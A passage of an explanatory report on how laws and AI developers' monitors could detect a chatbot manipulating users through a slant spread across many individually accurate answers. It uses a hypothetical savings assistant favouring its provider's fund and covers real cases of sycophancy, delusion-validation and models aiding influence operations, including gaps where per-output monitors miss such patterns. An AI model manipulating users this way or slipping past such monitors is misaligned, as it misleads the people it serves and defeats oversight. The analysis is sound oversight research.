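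The worker must show that the hostility was because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It must also be severe or pervasive enough that the worker found the environment hostile and a reasonable person would have too. The acts must also be connected. A court might refuse to combine an old incident with a recent one if different managers were responsible and the employer had dealt with the first. This rule prevents a worker from building a pattern out of unrelated grievances. Auditors who search a chatbot's records for a slant need a similar rule, although it is easier to apply to the savings assistant because one policy produced all its answers.

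### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
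3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they otherwise would not have chosen.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission favours a narrow interpretation of the ban because the penalties are so severe, but its guidelines are not binding. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

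The European Union amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

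### Whether a technique can lie in a series

The Act's preamble gives some support to judging outputs together. The European Commission's *Recital 29* mentions harms "that may be accumulated over time". But this phrase describes the harm, which could also build up from a single technique, such as a chatbot frightening a user in every reply until she becomes ill. The recital does not settle whether the technique itself can consist of many harmless replies.

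The wording of Article 5 seems to allow this. It concerns a system that deploys techniques, and does not require each technique to be visible in one output. The European Commission says the ban covers systems that exhibit manipulative behaviour, and combinations of techniques with a "compound impact". One of its examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which would normally take many conversations. The Commission also cites the Court of Justice's view, from consumer law, that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts a decision. A regulator could therefore argue that the savings assistant's selection of true points is a deceptive technique.

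The broader reading fits the text of Article 5 better, because the test is whether the techniques distorted someone's behaviour, and it doesn't require each output to do so. The argument for looking only at single outputs relies on the narrow interpretation and on the Commission's other examples. In those examples, a video flashes hidden images and a chatbot imitates a relative's voice, and an inspector could find either technique in one recording. The Commission also excludes minor influences, but an influence can be minor in each answer and substantial over a year. A court might still hesitate to impose such large fines for a pattern of individually acceptable answers.

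Even on the broader reading, the savings company might escape the ban because the harm to each customer is too small. The Commission says cumulative effects and the number of people affected both matter, but the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". A loss of $600 might be significant to a customer with few savings. If each customer lost only $60, it would be unclear whether any individual loss was large enough, even with a million customers.

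EU consumer law may suit this case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines a commercial practice to include a course of conduct and does not require significant harm. A regulator only has to show that the practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. A defence lawyer could argue that if the AI Act's drafters had wanted to cover courses of conduct, they could have copied the phrase from the Directive.

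### Effect in place of intention

Either an objective or an effect satisfies the third condition, so a regulator need not prove that anyone wanted to distort people's behaviour. According to the recital, the provider need not intend significant harm either. But the second condition refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The Commission interprets these as techniques designed to undermine people's free choice or that objectively aim to do so. This includes techniques that a system learned, without anyone intending it, from its training data or because human raters approved of them.

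The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. It does not explain how to tell incidental behaviour from learned behaviour. Article 5 does not apply the word "purposefully" to "deceptive techniques", and the Commission thinks misleading information can count as such a technique if it has the effect of deceiving people.

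An effect can therefore substitute for an intention to distort behaviour, but it can't prove the second condition by itself. Otherwise, any advice that led to a costly decision might count as a forbidden technique. The designed variant of the savings assistant meets the second condition most easily, because the company's instruction shows the slant's purpose. The trained variant might count as deceptive, but the company could call the slant incidental, and its defence would be stronger if it had tested for slant. The chance variant affects the customer but doesn't use a technique.

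### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, refers to patterns more directly. It defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition of manipulation specifically mentions multi-turn interactions and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect". A developer who tested only single replies would miss much of this risk.

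The Code's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it is voluntary and gives providers of the most advanced models one way to comply with part of the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that providers must always assess. But the savings company probably bought its model from one of these providers, so the provider would be responsible for the assessment. The provider might also regard a slant in one company's financial advice as too small or too unplanned to count.

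Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act and the Code both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers also need to assess the process, because developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release but not the harm it will do. They add that small harms to individuals may amount to large harm to society. The requirement of significant individual harm therefore leaves a more serious gap for aggregate manipulation than any uncertainty about the word "techniques" does.

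### What an AI provider's relation to its users supplies

Most of these laws depend on some link between the parties, on behaviour over time, and on a reasonable person's judgment, but they define these differently:

| Law | Link between the parties | Time | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net impression | Seller and consumers | Often a single advertisement | What a reasonable consumer would take from it |
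| Harassment of one person | Conduct targets the victim | At least two occasions | What a reasonable person with the defendant's information would think |
| Coercive behaviour | Partners, former partners or relatives | Repeated or continuous | What the accused knew or ought to have known |
| Hostile work environment | Employer and worker | Usually repeated, connected acts | What the worker and a reasonable person would find hostile |
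| Article 5(1)(a) | Provider or deployer and the people affected | No minimum; harm may accumulate | The likely effect on an average member of the group, or on a particular person |

An AI provider often supplies the first two elements. The savings customer has an account, which connects all hundred answers to her and to one company. She also relies on the company for advice, though she can leave far more easily than an abused partner or most employees. If the company keeps its logs, they cover the whole year. These links are weaker for someone who uses a chatbot without an account, and a person who asks only one question has no series of answers of her own.

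The reasonable-person standard is harder to apply to this case. A reasonable customer would notice nothing wrong with the savings assistant, so a law based on what she should have noticed would protect her very little. The test in harassment law is more promising because it considers what a reasonable person with the defendant's information would think. A reasonable person who knew about the company's secret instruction would immediately recognize the manipulation in the designed variant. In the trained variant, she would have the logs but might not think to count the answers in them. A legislature would have to decide whether a reasonable company would run that count and how large a slant it should look for.

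Another difference is that people who suffer harassment, coercive control or a hostile workplace usually know that something is wrong and can connect the incidents for a court, while the savings customer has no reason to complain. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, and national authorities can also investigate on their own initiative. If neither customers nor employees come forward, enforcement will probably depend on an authority or outside auditor deciding to compare the answers.

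## How AI developers review behaviour across many outputs

The company that runs a chatbot usually has the logs, so it can compare the chatbot's answers without waiting for an authority to ask. Large AI developers already do some of this, but their published methods are mostly designed to detect users who misuse a model, failures within one conversation, or political bias. These methods could easily miss a commercial slant as slight as the savings assistant's.

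### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic gave its model Claude the ability to operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The two requests can look identical, so a classifier that scores each interaction separately cannot tell them apart. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the method that Anthropic had added to its classifiers:

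1. A language model summarizes each interaction. The original can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the summary has a few hundred. It records what the user seemed to want, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes the kinds of use and possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
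3. The model also assigns a level of harm, following written guidance. Anthropic uses this to decide which reports people should read.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If she agrees that it suggests a violation, she opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.
5. If she confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The random sample in the fourth step matters because the model that wrote the report also chose the citations. The model has instructions to flag a list of specific harms and anything else that is overtly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

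Staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. These figures cover only the first step, summarization. A click farm would be revealed by the later reports on whole patterns of use, which Sumers and colleagues call "highly reliable" without giving figures.

A summary can also be accurate but omit the detail an auditor needs. One of the savings customer's conversations might become "The user asked about fund fees and received an accurate answer." A rater would find no fault with this summary, but it leaves out which fund the answer favoured, so even a hundred like it would not reveal the slant. Failing to ask for that detail is much worse than recording it with some errors. If the summarizer were told to record the favoured fund and got it right 90% of the time, the 60% share would appear as 58%,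 and an auditor would need about 240 answers to detect the slant instead of 153.

Each report usually covers one user, so a click farm that spreads its work over 500 accounts might escape notice. So might a slant in the answers given to customers who each ask only one question. Anthropic has another tool, Clio, which groups and summarizes conversations from many users to find broad patterns.

### 1.5 million separate conversations

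Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study how Claude affects the people who talk to it. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of "situational disempowerment". On their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three categories:

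- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant may distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the assistant, for instance by sending the romantic messages it writes word for word.

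A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the level of potential in each category as none, mild, moderate or severe for the rest. It found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe rates for the other two categories were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

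The larger model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. This is not a demanding standard, because a grader that called every conversation "mild" would meet it for every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter a lot when the outcome is so rare. If the grader wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The screening step could instead make the rate too low, because it dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise.

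Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they scored each conversation separately and did not follow people over time. Some transcripts contain more than a hundred exchanges, which let the researchers see what builds up within a conversation. Most of the patterns of reality distortion escalated. But if the savings customer asked her hundred questions in a hundred conversations, the researchers would count them as unrelated cases and probably rate each one "none".

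The rate also doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 200 conversations a year. If severe cases are spread randomly across conversations, about 14% of people will have at least one. If they are all concentrated among people whose every conversation is severe, only 0.076% of people will. Sharma and colleagues expect the effects of repeated disempowerment to compound, and recommend that future research study several sessions with the same user.

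They also found that the assistant distorted reality mostly by validating what users already believed and rarely by making things up. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, which is a problem for any developer that uses such ratings to judge its models.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI relied partly on such ratings when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It had put the update through automated tests, safety checks aimed mainly at malicious users, hands-on sessions with experts, and a trial with a small number of users. The trial looked beyond single outputs by pooling many replies, but it measured approval and usage, and people often approve of flattery.

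The training had a similar weakness. One change in the update rewarded the model for replies that users had rated highly. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The experts who said that the model felt slightly off had formed that impression informally over many replies, and it was closer to the truth than the measurements were. But the impression was vague, some testers were more worried about tone and style, and none of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time. The company released the update because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine, so the case is only weak evidence that their hunches should usually prevail.

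Two days after the update had reached all users, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. After withdrawing the update, it announced several changes to its review:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good.
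- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but not a slant that nobody has thought to test for. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time", but none of the announced changes specifically requires a trial that follows the same users for weeks.

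### Paired political questions

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that judges two answers together. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing political sides. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A grading model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score, even though a reviewer might pass either answer by itself.

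Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Developers have since released newer models, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still uses the test's 1,350 pairs.

Judging pairs has part of the same problem as judging single outputs. If the grader accepts small differences, a model could slightly favor one side in all 1,350 pairs and still score 100%. The published percentages also don't show which side got the worse answers. A model that gives worse answers to each side equally often could get the same score as one that always gives them to the same side. To detect a slight but consistent lean, the grader would have to record which side got the better answer and by how much, so the differences could be averaged.

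Graders also disagree about what even-handedness requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearer and better-supported argument. Claude rejected such pairs. Two models may agree because they miss the same problems, so their higher agreement does not show that they are better judges than people.

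OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model scores each answer separately for five kinds of bias, and OpenAI then compares the average scores for differently worded questions. Averaging can reveal a bias too faint to matter in any one answer, if each answer contains some trace of it. Bias was low on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

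One of the five kinds, "asymmetric coverage", is close to selective truth-telling. It applies when an answer emphasizes one legitimate perspective or omits others, and the user didn't ask for a one-sided account. Each of the savings assistant's answers mentions only one of two relevant points, so a strict grader might mark them all down. But an even-handed assistant that mentions one point at a time would get the same score, because the omission is just as large whichever fund it favours.

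OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. It counts only answers that look biased on their own, so it cannot rule out a slant in how often the model mentions each side.

Readers may learn little from a developer's tests about the products that other companies build with its models. Anthropic does not require businesses that build on Claude to follow its standards of even-handedness, and they can configure the model to reflect their own values. The savings company could therefore take a model with an excellent score and instruct it to favour the company's fund.

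### Scoring conversations and parts of answers

Both political tests use single questions. *CogManip* instead scores conversations in which a model and a simulated user each speak four times. It tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios each, and a grading model rated every conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies. The grading model also saw the reasoning that the tested model wrote before each reply, which may reveal a purpose that the reply hides.

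Obfuscation and certain forms of sycophancy were more common early in conversations, fabrication and false claims of authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence towards the end. This pattern comes from averages over many conversations. It resembles a sequence in which a model first defines the issue, then distorts the facts, and finally applies pressure, but some conversations may have begun with obfuscation and others ended with blackmail, without any single one going through all the stages.

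GPT-4o both simulated the user and did the grading, so the results do not show how real people would react. Four replies are also far too few to detect the savings assistant's bias. It would favour the provider's fund in at least three of four replies 48% of the time, compared with 31% for an even-handed assistant.

In *DarkPatterns-LLM*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2025) analyse single answers. Their method divides a text into overlapping segments, scores each for eight kinds of manipulation, and combines the scores in an average that gives more weight to the most manipulative segments. This is a sensible way to find the worst passage, but it cannot detect manipulation that accumulates across segments, because an average never exceeds the highest score in it. Ten segments that each score 0.2 get the same 0.2 as one. The method also projects harm over the following months, but only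 from that one text.

One benchmark has 401 examples, each with a harmful and a safe response to the same prompt. Six models, all now old, tried to recognize the harmful responses. On average, they did best on physical harm, at 84.3%, and worst on harm to autonomy, at 71.4%. Harm to autonomy includes deception and coercive persuasion, so the models struggled most with the category closest to manipulation, even when all the evidence was in one response.

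Developers' recent tests come closer to judging a whole conversation. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card, experts described users with particular aims and tactics, and another Claude model played those users. The tested model passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. A new set of 160 conversations covers influence operations, such as creating networks of fictitious citizens to post online. The simulated user often asks for ordinary-looking work, such as debugging code, editing text or sorting posts, and gradually reveals the deceptive purpose. The tested model fails if it gives even partial help.

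These conversations test arrangement well because the harm lies in how the tasks fit together. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. However, the tests check whether the model notices what a user is assembling, not whether it is steering the user. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor in severe scenarios where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

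| Method | What receives one verdict | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical summarization | Usually one user's interactions | Conspicuous sums, a known limit that the user exceeds, and arrangements whose details survive in the summaries |
| Disempowerment study | One conversation | Escalation within a conversation |
| OpenAI's user trial | Many users' reactions to a version | Sums and thresholds, but only in what the trial measures |
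| Anthropic's paired prompts | Two answers | One-sided selection or emphasis that is large enough to see in a pair |
| OpenAI's political test | One answer, with averages afterwards | Sums of faint traces, and one-sided selection within an answer |
| *CogManip* | Four replies | Short arrangements of tactics |
| *DarkPatterns-LLM* | One answer, in segments | The worst passage, but not a sum |
| Anthropic's conversation tests | One conversation | A harmful project divided into ordinary tasks |

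### Privacy and false alarms

Reviewing a person's whole history requires storing her conversations and linking them to her. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts, and a year of these conversations together is more sensitive than any one of them. The record could also help a company manipulate her, because it shows what has changed her mind before. Anthropic restricts access to its summaries as strictly as access to the original conversations. This limits who can read the summaries, but they still have to be kept.

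How much a company has to store depends on what it is looking for. To find out whether the savings assistant favours the provider's fund across all customers, the company can mark each answer as favouring one side or the other and discard the names. To find out whether one customer has heard more than fifty-five favourable points, it has to keep a count for her, but not the text. It would need her linked conversations to discover that the assistant returns to her fear of poverty whenever she hesitates. The first two checks need less data and are more private, but they work only if somebody has already decided what to count.

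More review also produces more false alarms. Suppose one user in a thousand runs a click farm, and a monitor catches 95% of these users but also flags 1% of everyone else. About 91% of the users it flags will be innocent, many of them perhaps software testers who click the same button all day for work, so a person should check the original interactions before anyone loses an account. A false alarm about the savings assistant would be less serious, because the company could investigate its own product without accusing a customer.

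### Why single outputs might still come first

There is a good case for keeping per-output review as the main safeguard. It can block an answer before anyone reads it, while a review of a series can begin only after several answers have gone out. It also allows a specific reason for each rejection and does not require a company to build a file on anyone. Many of the worst cases are visible in single replies. In some conversations that Sharma and colleagues' method rated severe, the assistant told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

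By comparison, there is little evidence so far that very slight slants change people's minds, and the eight-week trial of covert persuasion found hardly any effect. A company with a limited budget would therefore have reason to spend most of it on reviewing single outputs. It would still have reason to keep some for comparing outputs, because once the savings company has decided to compare mentions of the funds, counting them takes very little work.

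### Why a provider should not be the only one to look

A company may not want to find a slant in its own answers. In the designed variant, the savings company already knows about the slant and profits from it. In the trained variant, it might suspect a slant but prefer not to check, because if it found one, it would have to either give up sales or knowingly mislead customers. Legal duties could change that incentive, but somebody would still have to check the company's answers.

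The AI developers' own tests show milder versions of this problem. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but outside evaluators helped assess some serious risks. In the political tests, both companies used one of their own models as the main grader. Anthropic repeated part of its test with GPT-5 as the grader and got broadly similar results, which makes simple favouritism less likely. It also published its prompts and grading instructions, as did Sharma and colleagues, so outsiders can repeat the measurements on other models. But a company can train its model to pass a public test, so an auditor would also need questions the company has not seen.

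An outside auditor could learn a lot about the savings assistant without any customer's data by asking it paired questions about the two funds through the app customers use. To rule out a slant that appears only when the assistant remembers a customer, she would need long test conversations or access to real ones. As one compromise, she could write the counting rule, the company could run it on its logs, and she could check a random sample of the underlying conversations with the names removed.

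An outside auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and an auditor with access to the logs is another person who could leak them. The auditor also cannot settle how often a fair adviser would mention the provider's fund, but she could require the company to write down, before anyone counts the answers, what share of them it thinks could fairly mention the fund and why.
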